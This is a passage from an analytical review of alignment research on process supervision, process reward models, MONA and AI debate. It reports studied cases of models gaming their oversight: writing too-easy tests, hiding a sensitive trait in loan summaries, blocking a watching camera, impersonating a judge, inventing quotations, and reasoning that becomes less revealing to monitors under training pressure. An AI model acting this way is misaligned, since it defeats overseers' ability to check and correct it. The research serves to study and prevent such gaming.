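In mathematics, unlike in most agent scaffolds, people have checked hundreds of thousands of individual steps, because their judgements help models solve problems. Developers use these judgements to train process reward models, which score each step of a written solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) that such a model was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final answers. They also called the method "inherently safer", citing Ought's argument for supervising process.

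Here the developers themselves linked their technique to an earlier proposal. Whether the technique's success vindicates that proposal depends partly on how one interprets the proposal, because two quite different ideas share its name.

### Two ideas with one name

Process-based supervision, as Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun set it out for Ought, is a way of building a system. Developers break a long task into short ones that make sense individually, and train a component for each using human demonstrations or feedback. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system might clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. Ought also wanted to limit both the "black-box compute" inside each component and any memory that people can't interpret. A component that does little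 hidden computation has less opportunity to build up extensive knowledge that its overseers lack.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the name for a rule about training, which is never to reinforce an action because of its consequences in the real world:

1. The AI thinks without access to the internet or to people, then proposes an action.
2. A supervisor audits some of the proposals and rates them before anyone carries them out.
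3. The rating adjusts only the thinking that led to that proposal. What happens after the action has no effect on training.

Suppose a shop asks an AI to increase its sales. The AI thinks for five hours in a way that nobody can follow, then proposes an email to customers. So much hidden computation goes against Ought's version, but Karnofsky's allows it. If the email subtly misleads customers and sales rise, ordinary training on sales would make the AI more likely to mislead them again. Under Karnofsky's rule, the rise in sales doesn't affect the AI's training, because the supervisor rated the email before anyone sent it.

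*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) makes much the same argument. An assistant trained with feedback on individual actions can still change what its users want, but those later changes don't affect the reward for the action, so training doesn't select for them. The paper lists this among the then-untested reasons for using process-based feedback.

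Supervising is difficult in both versions. A computer can optimise a chip's layout for power use and area, but Uesato and colleagues point out that a supervisor would need detailed expert knowledge to approve each design decision. They thought process-based methods would be generally competitive only if people came to understand more, perhaps with help from amplification or debate. A supervisor can also approve a proposal that looks better than it is, so training still favours persuasive proposals. Karnofsky considers making persuasive proposals a much less dangerous habit to reinforce than seeking power in the real world.

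### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome feedback for language models. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model correctly multiplied 3 by 2, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the result, which gave the right answer, 12. Checking only the final answer would miss this mistake, so the team also measured trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contained a mistake.

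The researchers trained two kinds of reward model. The outcome reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. For the process reward model, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and the model learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct. The table shows the results when the researchers generated 96 solutions to each problem and chose one.

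| How the model learned to write solutions | How the team chose a solution | Wrong final answers (%) | Trace errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Rewards for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
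| Rewards from the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Imitation, then rewards from the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then rewards from the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

With majority voting, the model rewarded for right answers got about as many answers wrong as the one that imitated human solutions, but its reasoning was faulty much more often. This is evidence that process-based feedback improves a property that matters for oversight, but it is noisy because people judged only 200 solutions per model. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters found it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

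Outcome labels were nearly as good as step labels once a reward model had learned from them. A model that had seen only five worked examples of human reasoning made trace errors just 5.5% of the time when the outcome reward model supplied its rewards. That reward model's judgements matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. By contrast, when users rate an assistant, manipulating them may be a good way to get a high rating.

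The study's fullest version of process supervision treated each step as a separate task. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, a program kept the one the process reward model scored highest, and the model then learned to imitate the resulting solutions. This did no better than using the outcome reward model. Since the two kinds of feedback mostly agree in mathematics, we would expect this result whether or not the safety claim is true.

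### The negative alignment tax

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. People then labelled the steps in order as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one, and produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The process reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each step being correct. A ten-step solution with 0.98 for every step scores about 0.82, but only about 0.25 if one step gets 0.3 instead.

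"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested its process reward model by generating up to 1,860 solutions per problem and checking the final answer of the solution the model ranked highest. That answer was correct for 78.2% of 500 problems. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process reward model's lead over both grew with the number of solutions. On recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

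This comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels still produced better reward models than outcome labels did, even when the outcome labels came from the large model, which could mark a solution as wrong when bad reasoning happened to reach the right answer.

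OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described the result as a "negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain", meaning that the safer method also performs better. The experiments measured performance as the share of chosen solutions with the right final answer. They did not measure safety, or even count errors in the reasoning traces as Uesato and colleagues had done.

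OpenAI also wrote that process supervision directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. But in these experiments, Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, and used the reward models only to rank its finished solutions. They describe a worst case in which a model learns to exploit an imperfect reward and becomes misaligned. No model in the experiment could have learned to do this, whichever kind of supervision the reward model had.

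The best argument that the study does bear on safety comes from the ranking. Each additional solution gives a flawed reward model another chance to score a convincing mistake highest, so a growing lead suggests that the process reward model was less prone to this error, at least on randomly sampled solutions. This result has some value, although a model trained to exploit the reward model might find mistakes that random sampling would almost never produce.

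Outcomes also helped to produce the step labels. Labellers could see the correct final answer, and the researchers mostly gave them convincing solutions with wrong final answers. Neither would be possible for the decades-long forecasts that Ought had in mind. The study is a partial implementation of Ought's version. People judged steps on their merits, but on problems with known answers, and nothing limited the hidden computation behind each step.

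The study has almost no bearing on Karnofsky's version. A model that writes out a solution takes no action in the real world, so rewarding it for the right answer doesn't break his rule. Since process and outcome supervision both comply, comparing them can't show whether following the rule makes a system safer.

OpenAI said it was unknown how far its results would generalise beyond mathematics. Two years later, *FindTheFlaws* (2025) still treated this as an open question for fields such as medicine, law and biology, where mistakes are less clear-cut.

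### Step labels made from outcomes

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to produce them automatically. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, take a solution up to some step *i* and have a model finish it *N* times. If *a*ⱼ is the final answer of continuation *j* and *a*\* is the correct answer, the label for the step is

*y*ᵢ = (number of continuations with *a*ⱼ = *a*\*) / *N*

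If 6 of 8 continuations from a step reach the right answer, the step's label is 0.75. Wang and colleagues call this the soft version. They trained their reward model on a hard version, which labels a step 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise, so the same step would get a 1.

A step's label depends only on the final answers reached from it, and nobody judges the step itself. Two steps that lead to the right answer equally often therefore get the same label, however different they are. Once a model has written that there are two days in a day, nearly every continuation will double Tyrion's six masks and reach the right answer, 12. The step's label would then be close to 1, even though a person would reject it.

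*AutoPSV* (2024) gives a theorem that an ideally trained outcome reward model, applied to a partial solution, estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Its method derives step labels from changes in that estimate. Math-Shepherd measures the same chance more directly, by finishing the solution several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer.

In mathematics this is often a reasonable approximation. But suppose developers label each step in an assistant's conversations by how often continuations from that step leave the user satisfied. If 5 of 8 continuations succeed after an honest step and 7 of 8 after a flattering one, the soft labels are 0.625 and 0.875, and training favours flattery. Ought wanted to supervise process to avoid this kind of incentive. A process reward model trained on such labels is a degenerate implementation, because it gives feedback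 on every step but the feedback doesn't depend on whether anyone approves of the step.

Reinforcement learning with Math-Shepherd still raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, while an outcome reward model reached 81.8% and 31.3%. On MATH, the automatic labels also did better than OpenAI's human labels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data and to the human labels being for a different model's solutions. Step-by-step rewards can therefore beat outcome rewards even without the mechanism that distinguishes process-based supervision, so their better performance is weak evidence for that mechanism.

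### Why step rewards can be outcome rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, make the connection between the two kinds of reward exact. They use the advantage function, which measures how much a step improves the expected result:

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

V(*s*) is the expected final reward starting from a partial solution *s*, and Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected final reward after adding step *a*. Both assume a fixed policy for choosing the remaining steps. If 4 of 8 continuations succeed before a step and 6 of 8 succeed after it, the step's estimated advantage, Q − V, is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. Jia and colleagues prove that a process reward model built from such advantages is optimal, whichever policy is used to compute them.

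For a written solution, it is easy to see why. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 at the start, then 0.75, 0.625 and finally 1 after each of three steps. The rewards for the steps add up to

0.25 − 0.125 + 0.375 = 0.5

The intermediate values cancel, leaving the final result minus the starting value. Since every solution to the problem has the same starting value, a model that maximises the total of these step rewards also maximises its final result. Adding up the success rates themselves, rather than their changes, doesn't have this property, and Jia and colleagues show that it can lead to worse results.

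Detailed feedback on every step can leave a system's incentive to game the outcome unchanged. A developer could truthfully say that the system is rewarded for each step, even though its best strategy is the same as if it were rewarded only at the end.

Jia and colleagues also prove that learning from outcomes needs no more data than learning from true step rewards, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps, provided that the data cover the relevant steps well enough. They conclude that any performance gap between the two methods probably comes from the limitations of current algorithms. If they are right, better algorithms could remove the performance advantage behind the negative alignment tax.

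But the theorem assumes that the measured outcome is the sum of the true rewards for the steps. That assumption fails when a manipulative step improves the measured outcome but worsens the real one, so the theorem doesn't make human judgement of steps redundant for safety. It is a reason to test that judgement on tasks where a competent supervisor would reject some steps that improve the score.

### Noisy labels and current practice

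In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen group tested what process reward models learn from different labels. They had each model choose the best of eight solutions to problems from seven benchmarks. Then they had it find the first mistake in a solution, or conclude that there was none. They scored the second task with F1, which is high only if a model both finds mistakes and accepts correct solutions.

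| Source of the step labels | Samples | Right answers, best of eight (%) | Finding mistakes (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, from Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Continuations, from Zhang and colleagues | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judgements by another language model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Judgements by people, from OpenAI | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The model trained on human labels was by far the best at finding mistakes, though it used the least data. The model trained on Zhang and colleagues' own continuation labels was slightly better at choosing answers, so anyone who looked only at final answers would have preferred it. None of the four models chose answers as well as a majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

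Continuations are misleading because they measure how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. That likelihood also depends on the model, since a strong one can recover from a wrong step and a weak one can make mistakes after a correct step. Hard labels add to the problem because they count a step as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. If a solution with a wrong step still reaches the right answer 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. Wang and colleagues had seen signs of this. With four continuations, their hard labels matched human judgements on 86% of a sample of steps, but further continuations made the labels less accurate.

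Zhang and colleagues kept a solution in their training data only when the continuations and a language model judge agreed on where the mistake was. This left about 40% of the solutions, and a reward model trained on them was much better at finding mistakes than one trained on continuation labels alone.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1 and dropped them. In its 2025 report on R1, the company says that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. It also says that a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, in which the model in training exploits flaws in its reward. DeepSeek thought process reward models were useful for ranking answers or guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

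*VeriGate* (2026) also warns that models trained directly on process rewards can hack them by exploiting their regular errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models bring back the gameability that developers had removed by checking outcomes with a program. Ought's safety claim was that the system would have no outcome measure to game, but a learned judge of steps gives it another measure to game, even when the judge's labels come from people.

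Process reward models are still in use, mostly as verifiers and guides to search. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses one in a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, where each step must be logical and supported by the text. *BioPRM* (2026) checks the steps of biological laboratory protocols. It is less clear how well these models work on harder material. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing process reward models typically failed on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step.

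Automatic labelling is now common, and *MM-PRM* (2025) says the most effective labels come from tree search, a more elaborate way of exploring continuations. For agents, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that developers have to use an action's eventual outcomes to estimate whether it was correct. In mathematics, labels inferred from outcomes depart only from Ought's version of the proposal. But an agent's actions can affect the world, and Karnofsky's rule forbids rewarding them for their consequences.

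### MONA

Probably the most direct experiment on the safety idea comes from Google DeepMind, where Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2025) tested a method very close to Karnofsky's version. They call it MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". If *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and *T* is the last step, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts step *t* to increase

*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*_T

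so the model can learn to do something now that makes a later reward easier to get. MONA adjusts the step to increase only

*r*ₜ + approvalₜ

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The overseer may think far ahead, but the model gains nothing by arranging its own future rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three environments:

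- **Tests and code.** A language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a reward if the program passes. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, the later pass could not reinforce an easy test.
- **Loan applications.** A language model summarises an application without mentioning a sensitive characteristic of the applicant, then makes a decision from the summary. The rewards favoured biased decisions. Ordinary training taught the model to encode the characteristic in the summary, and MONA removed the incentive to do so.
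- **A camera in a grid.** A simple agent pushes boxes into a hole and is supposed to stop after one. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera that watches the hole, so that it could push in more boxes and collect more reward. With MONA, it did not learn to do this.

In the test-writing case, suppose the final program passes 60% of the time after careful tests and 95% after easy ones. Ordinary training on that result favours easy tests. If the overseer rates the careful tests 0.9 and the easy ones 0.3, MONA favours careful tests, even if the overseer doesn't know that easy tests would be a way to cheat.

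This is a partial implementation of Karnofsky's version that keeps its distinguishing mechanism. The experiments used ordinary training as a control and measured the property the safety argument predicts, so they support the safety claim far better than a gain in accuracy would. But the tasks were small, and the language models took only two steps. Overseers could also judge each step reasonably well, which is the hardest condition to meet when the work is beyond human ability.

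MONA doesn't prevent a model from fooling its overseer within a single step, and it can make a system less useful. If a step is worth 10 but the overseer expects it to be worth 2, training will favour a step that is worth 5 and that the overseer expects to be worth 5. A negative alignment tax in mathematics is no reason to expect one from MONA, because the most valuable long-term plans may be the ones whose steps an overseer can't appreciate in advance.

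### Rewarding text that people also monitor

Process reward models score written reasoning, which people now also read to detect misbehaviour. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues expected process supervision to make reasoning easier to interpret, since it encourages models to follow a process that people endorse. But if developers reward reasoning for looking acceptable, a model may learn to leave out the parts that look bad. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that training pressure on a model's reasoning can make the text less informative about what the model is doing.

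Suppose a model misbehaves on 10% of tasks, and the misbehaviour is visible in its reasoning 90% of the time. A monitor that reads the reasoning then misses misbehaviour on 1% of tasks. If rewarding better-looking reasoning lowers misbehaviour to 8% of tasks but leaves only 20% of it visible, the monitor misses misbehaviour on 6.4% of tasks, even though the model misbehaves slightly less often.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it does not show its models' chains of thought to its automated graders. This is quite a change from recommending rewards for each step of reasoning, though people dispute whether safety researchers ever broadly agreed on process-based training. Lightman and colleagues used a process reward model only to rank finished solutions. This avoids the problem of rewarding a model for its chain of thought, because ranking doesn't train the model that writes the solutions.

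Ought's version is harder to reconcile with monitoring when the steps are a model's own reasoning, because supervising those steps means training on people's judgements of them. Ought's limit on hidden computation was supposed to leave little room for reasoning outside the text, but ordinary process reward models impose no such limit. Karnofsky's version doesn't require rewarding the reasoning text. A supervisor can rate the proposed email to the shop's customers without seeing the five hours of thinking behind it, and a separate monitor can read that thinking without its verdict being used in training.

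## Debate between models and the debate proposal

Like "process-based supervision", "debate" refers to more than one idea. In the 2018 proposal, two models compete to convince a judge, and training rewards the winner. The popular technique called multi-agent debate has little in common with this, but other experiments keep the proposal's mechanism, so we can compare what each kind of evidence supports.

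### The 2018 game

Irving and colleagues meant their zero-sum game to provide a training reward, so a trained model can answer without an opponent or a judge.

In the debate proposal, the agents choose their own answers rather than being assigned opposite sides. They may give the same answer and compete over who supports it better. An agent assigned a wrong answer could win only by fooling the judge, and Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid rewarding that. They also wanted the agents to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one might tell lies that the other couldn't expose.

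The safety argument has two steps. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, honesty is the best strategy, and if training finds the best strategy, the trained models will be honest. Irving and colleagues saw ways for both steps to fail. Judges might favour whatever they already believe. Training might also go in circles, with both agents becoming honest and forgetting how to expose lies, until one starts lying again and wins.

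"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with handwritten digits in which two agents saw the whole image and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One agent defended the right digit and the other a wrong one. The classifier was 59.4% accurate with six random pixels, and the honest agent won 88.9% of debates when the agents chose the six pixels. About half of that gain came from making the dishonest agent name a digit in advance. The agents were search programs with no training in debate. The experiment also doesn't show how much having an opposing agent contributed, because it compared debate with random pixels rather than with pixels chosen by a single agent.

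### Multi-agent debate

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a language model answer a question, read each other's answers and try again. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes the method as *N* models doing this for *T* rounds, with the most common answer in the last round taken as the result. No judge is involved, and no model earns a reward for exposing another's mistake. Du and colleagues found that the method beat single-model baselines on six reasoning, factuality and question-answering tasks.

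The baseline for a debate among *N* models should be a vote among *N* models that don't read one another's answers, rather than a single model, because that comparison shows whether the discussion adds anything. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) found that multi-agent debate did not reliably beat methods without discussion, although tuning how readily the agents agreed could make it the best method tested. *Debate or Vote* (Choi and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of having several models from the effect of letting them communicate. Voting alone raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 72.1% to 76.9% with one small model, and from 62.0% to 72.4% with another. The paper concluded that voting accounts for most of the gain attributed to debate.

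Later results are similar. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate "only slightly beats voting on average". In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a small model scored 66.7% on hard exam questions when its copies each corrected their own answers alone, and 60.7% when they debated. Yet *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that researchers had mostly settled on one design by convention, without systematically comparing it with others.

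Discussion adds little, as we should expect. If three of five models are right and each copies the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group, the expected number of right answers is still three. Discussion helps only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones, and multi-agent debate doesn't reward models for making right answers more persuasive.

Multi-agent debate therefore only resembles the 2018 proposal. Neither its early success nor its disappointing results since then are evidence about whether honest debaters win before a judge.

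### Does debate help a weaker judge?

Experiments with judges are much closer to the proposal. Many use stories from QuALITY, the reading test from the sandwiching experiment, and hide the story from the judge. The debaters can quote from it, so they know more than the judge even if they don't reason better. Irving and colleagues recommended this kind of substitute in 2018.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues used this design in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (2024). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. This is encouraging because an easily misled judge should do worse as debaters become more persuasive.

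But hiding the story from the judge makes any method of finding relevant quotations look good. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had all the information but was a weaker model. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer, and didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal infer that some of the gains in the earlier experiments came from finding evidence, not from checking it better.

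Carro and colleagues tested human judges without hiding a text from them. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements in each pair, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. The judges picked a statement before and after reading the debate.

| Judges and method | Right before (%) | Right after (%) |
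|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| People, debate, then a related question | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| People, debate and a weighted group vote | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 | 78.9 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because the people in that group started below the 50% they would have got by guessing. If the debate had only made them doubt their beliefs and guess, they would have gained almost 9 of the 16 points. The consultancy group could not have improved by guessing. After reading, the debate group was about 9 points more accurate than the consultancy group, a useful but modest difference. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that improvement was not statistically significant.

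They also found that persuasion can mislead judges. When panels of similar judges deliberated, those in the minority with a right answer gave it up more often than those in the minority with a wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. The critic raised the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Letting the models reply to each other made no measurable difference.

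Because this critic was free to agree and both models could win, the experiment is closer to the model-written criticism that Saunders and colleagues studied than to the 2018 game. A commenter on an earlier post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, wrote that it "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and the researchers agreed that the setup wasn't adversarial. The post had nevertheless claimed "strong evidence for debate's validity as a self-play mechanism", although self-play means training a model against copies of itself. The later paper's claims are more careful, and it treats the value of rebuttals in training as out of scope.

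### Training models to debate

The safety argument is about what models learn when winning earns a reward. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models on debates about hidden QuALITY stories in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that debate was the only method they tested in which the judge became significantly more accurate as the debater became stronger. He also warned that an earlier experiment had made consultancy look worse than it was, because its judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

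The best test so far is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). A Gemini model, Alice, solved mathematics problems. A second copy, Bob, criticised Alice's solution, and a weaker model that stayed fixed during training voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. For example, if six votes went to Alice, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The experiment used correct answers only to measure the results.

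Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included comments impersonating the judge or Bob. Her rewards rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed roughly constant for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held up. Her peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when a program checked her answers. Bob therefore closed 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

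This partial implementation measures a promised benefit of the proposal, that an opponent would stop a model from deceiving its judge. Peak accuracy is only 2 points higher, but the lasting accuracy matters more because developers without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

Bob's behaviour is less reassuring. Kenton and colleagues instructed Bob to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but Bob learned to quibble. Bob gained only when the judge rejected Alice's answer, so whenever Alice was right, Bob had to mislead the judge to gain anything. The 2018 game would have let Bob give the same answer as Alice. With no word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

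They also weakened the judge by removing its written reasoning and keeping its responses short. Bob then invented quotations, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and Alice more accurate, which gives some support to the claim that lies are easy to refute. But her replies also relied on capital letters and accusations. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict. He improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so convincing a judge of the truth is evidently a different skill from knowing it.

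It is also unclear how much the rivalry contributes. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), from the research group Arcadia Alignment, a model wrote many solutions and the researchers favoured those that a weak judge scored highest. This lowered accuracy on programming problems, and adding a critic fixed that. But selecting the most damaging of ten criticisms worked no better than using an ordinary one. If that holds in general, a fixed critic provides the benefit, and training it to win adds nothing.

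Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary experiments, where a critic that didn't learn was no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main analysis and calls its result inconclusive, so the disagreement is unresolved. Just as the voting comparison settled the question for multi-agent debate, a larger study could settle this one by training Alice against a fixed Bob and against a learning Bob with the same amount of computation.

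The judge in the main experiment could also solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The problems were in mathematics, which has definite answers, and none of the training involved a human judge or a question about values.

### Arguments that nobody can check

In most of these experiments the judge could read the whole argument. The 2018 proposal was also meant for arguments far too large to read, where the debaters would narrow their disagreement to a single point. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of her figures must be wrong. Bob picks a half she got wrong, she divides it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

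This works only if Bob knows which half is wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described cases where he doesn't, called obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) also uses prime numbers to explain the problem. Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 10, none from 11 to 20, and so on up to 90. Only the last of her nine claims is false, since 8,051 is 83 × 97.

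Bob can find this factor easily, but he might not be able to if the number were hundreds of digits long. He could still know that Alice was wrong, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If she made 100 claims and he had to guess which was false, he would be right 1% of the time. Alice may not know which one is false either, so even reading her thoughts might not help. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming perfect debaters, who could find any factor.

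Prover-estimator debate removes the need to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now gives the probability that each part is true. Alice chooses a part where she thinks his estimate is wrong, and they continue with that part until they reach something the judge can check.

With 100 claims, Bob can say that each is 99% likely to be true. His estimates imply that about one is false, which fits his view that the number isn't prime. Alice gains very little by disputing his estimates for the 99 true claims, because each is off by only 0.01. If she disputes his estimate for the false one, she draws attention to her own mistake.

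But suppose the number is prime and all 100 claims are true. Bob could give the same estimates, and an honest Alice would also gain very little by correcting them. The protocol therefore protects honest provers only when their arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't change the conclusion. An argument that fails if any one of 100 parts is false isn't stable, but an argument from the average of 100 studies can be, because a slight doubt about each study barely changes the average.

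The guarantee also depends on whether training finds good strategies. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on QuALITY, and report that the agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or stopped providing useful information. They argue that the models' small size isn't the only cause, but they started with models of one billion parameters, so their result is weak evidence about what larger models would learn.

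### Would the new protocol vindicate the old claim?

Prover-estimator debate keeps much of the original debate proposal. Two models still compete, one still gains from the other's errors, and a weaker judge still has to check only a small part of the argument. If the new protocol eventually works well with capable models and human judges, that would be real evidence that this kind of competition can make supervision easier. People might also be tempted to conclude that the original proposal was right all along, especially since Irving co-wrote both papers.

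Success with the new game would be little evidence that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because we would expect the game to work about equally well whether or not that claim holds for ordinary debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the protocol because the claim fails for obfuscated arguments, at least when the debaters have limited computing power. The original paper treated the claim as something to test in each setting. It may well be true where Bob can find Alice's mistakes, and the mathematics experiment gives it some support there.

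Other changes would leave even less of the 2018 argument intact. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that competing agents send misleading messages in order to win, and that agents seeking consensus suppress useful disagreement. Their own protocol replaces the zero-sum game with collaboration, and they report that it finds errors better than earlier kinds of multi-agent debate. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for honesty but rejected the idea because the agents could agree on the same lie. If the collaborative protocol also proved safe under heavy training, that would count against the 2018 proposal, because it would suggest that models don't need to be opponents.

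## Goalpost drift in what a proposal is said to have claimed

People can only credit the 2018 debate proposal with the success of a different protocol by redescribing what the proposal claimed. Doing this after the results come in is goalpost drift. They can broaden the idea until it includes a success, or change the property by which they judge success.

Restating factored cognition's "small tasks that hide the wider problem" as "reasoning in steps" makes the idea broader. The broader an idea is, the less credit its author deserves when a later technique matches it. Suppose that in 2018 ten kinds of technique seemed equally likely to become the main way of improving language models. Someone who guessed one had a 10% chance of being right, so someone with foresight was at most 10 times as likely to be right as a guesser. If the description covered eight of the ten, someone with foresight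 would be at most 1.25 times as likely to be right. If the author chose the description after seeing which technique won, a match would be equally likely with or without foresight.

Process supervision shows how the claimed property can change. OpenAI recommended it partly for safety but measured only performance in mathematics. It linked the two cautiously, saying that better performance could increase adoption and that it believed this would have good side effects for alignment. The drift begins when someone cites the accuracy as proof of safety. Many properties of a technique could be cited this way, such as accuracy, cost, popularity, readability and honesty. If each of these five independently has a 50% chance of looking good, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

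Critics can also move the goalposts by narrowing an idea until no success could count. Suppose someone gets amplification to work with a trained model splitting up the questions, and a critic objects that the proposal required a person. When a person does the splitting, the critic objects that the model learned from rewards instead of imitation. Christiano's account allows both a model that splits up the questions and learning from rewards. Critics who insist on isolation in factored cognition aren't moving the goalposts, since Ought itself required isolation.

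### The consensus that may not have existed

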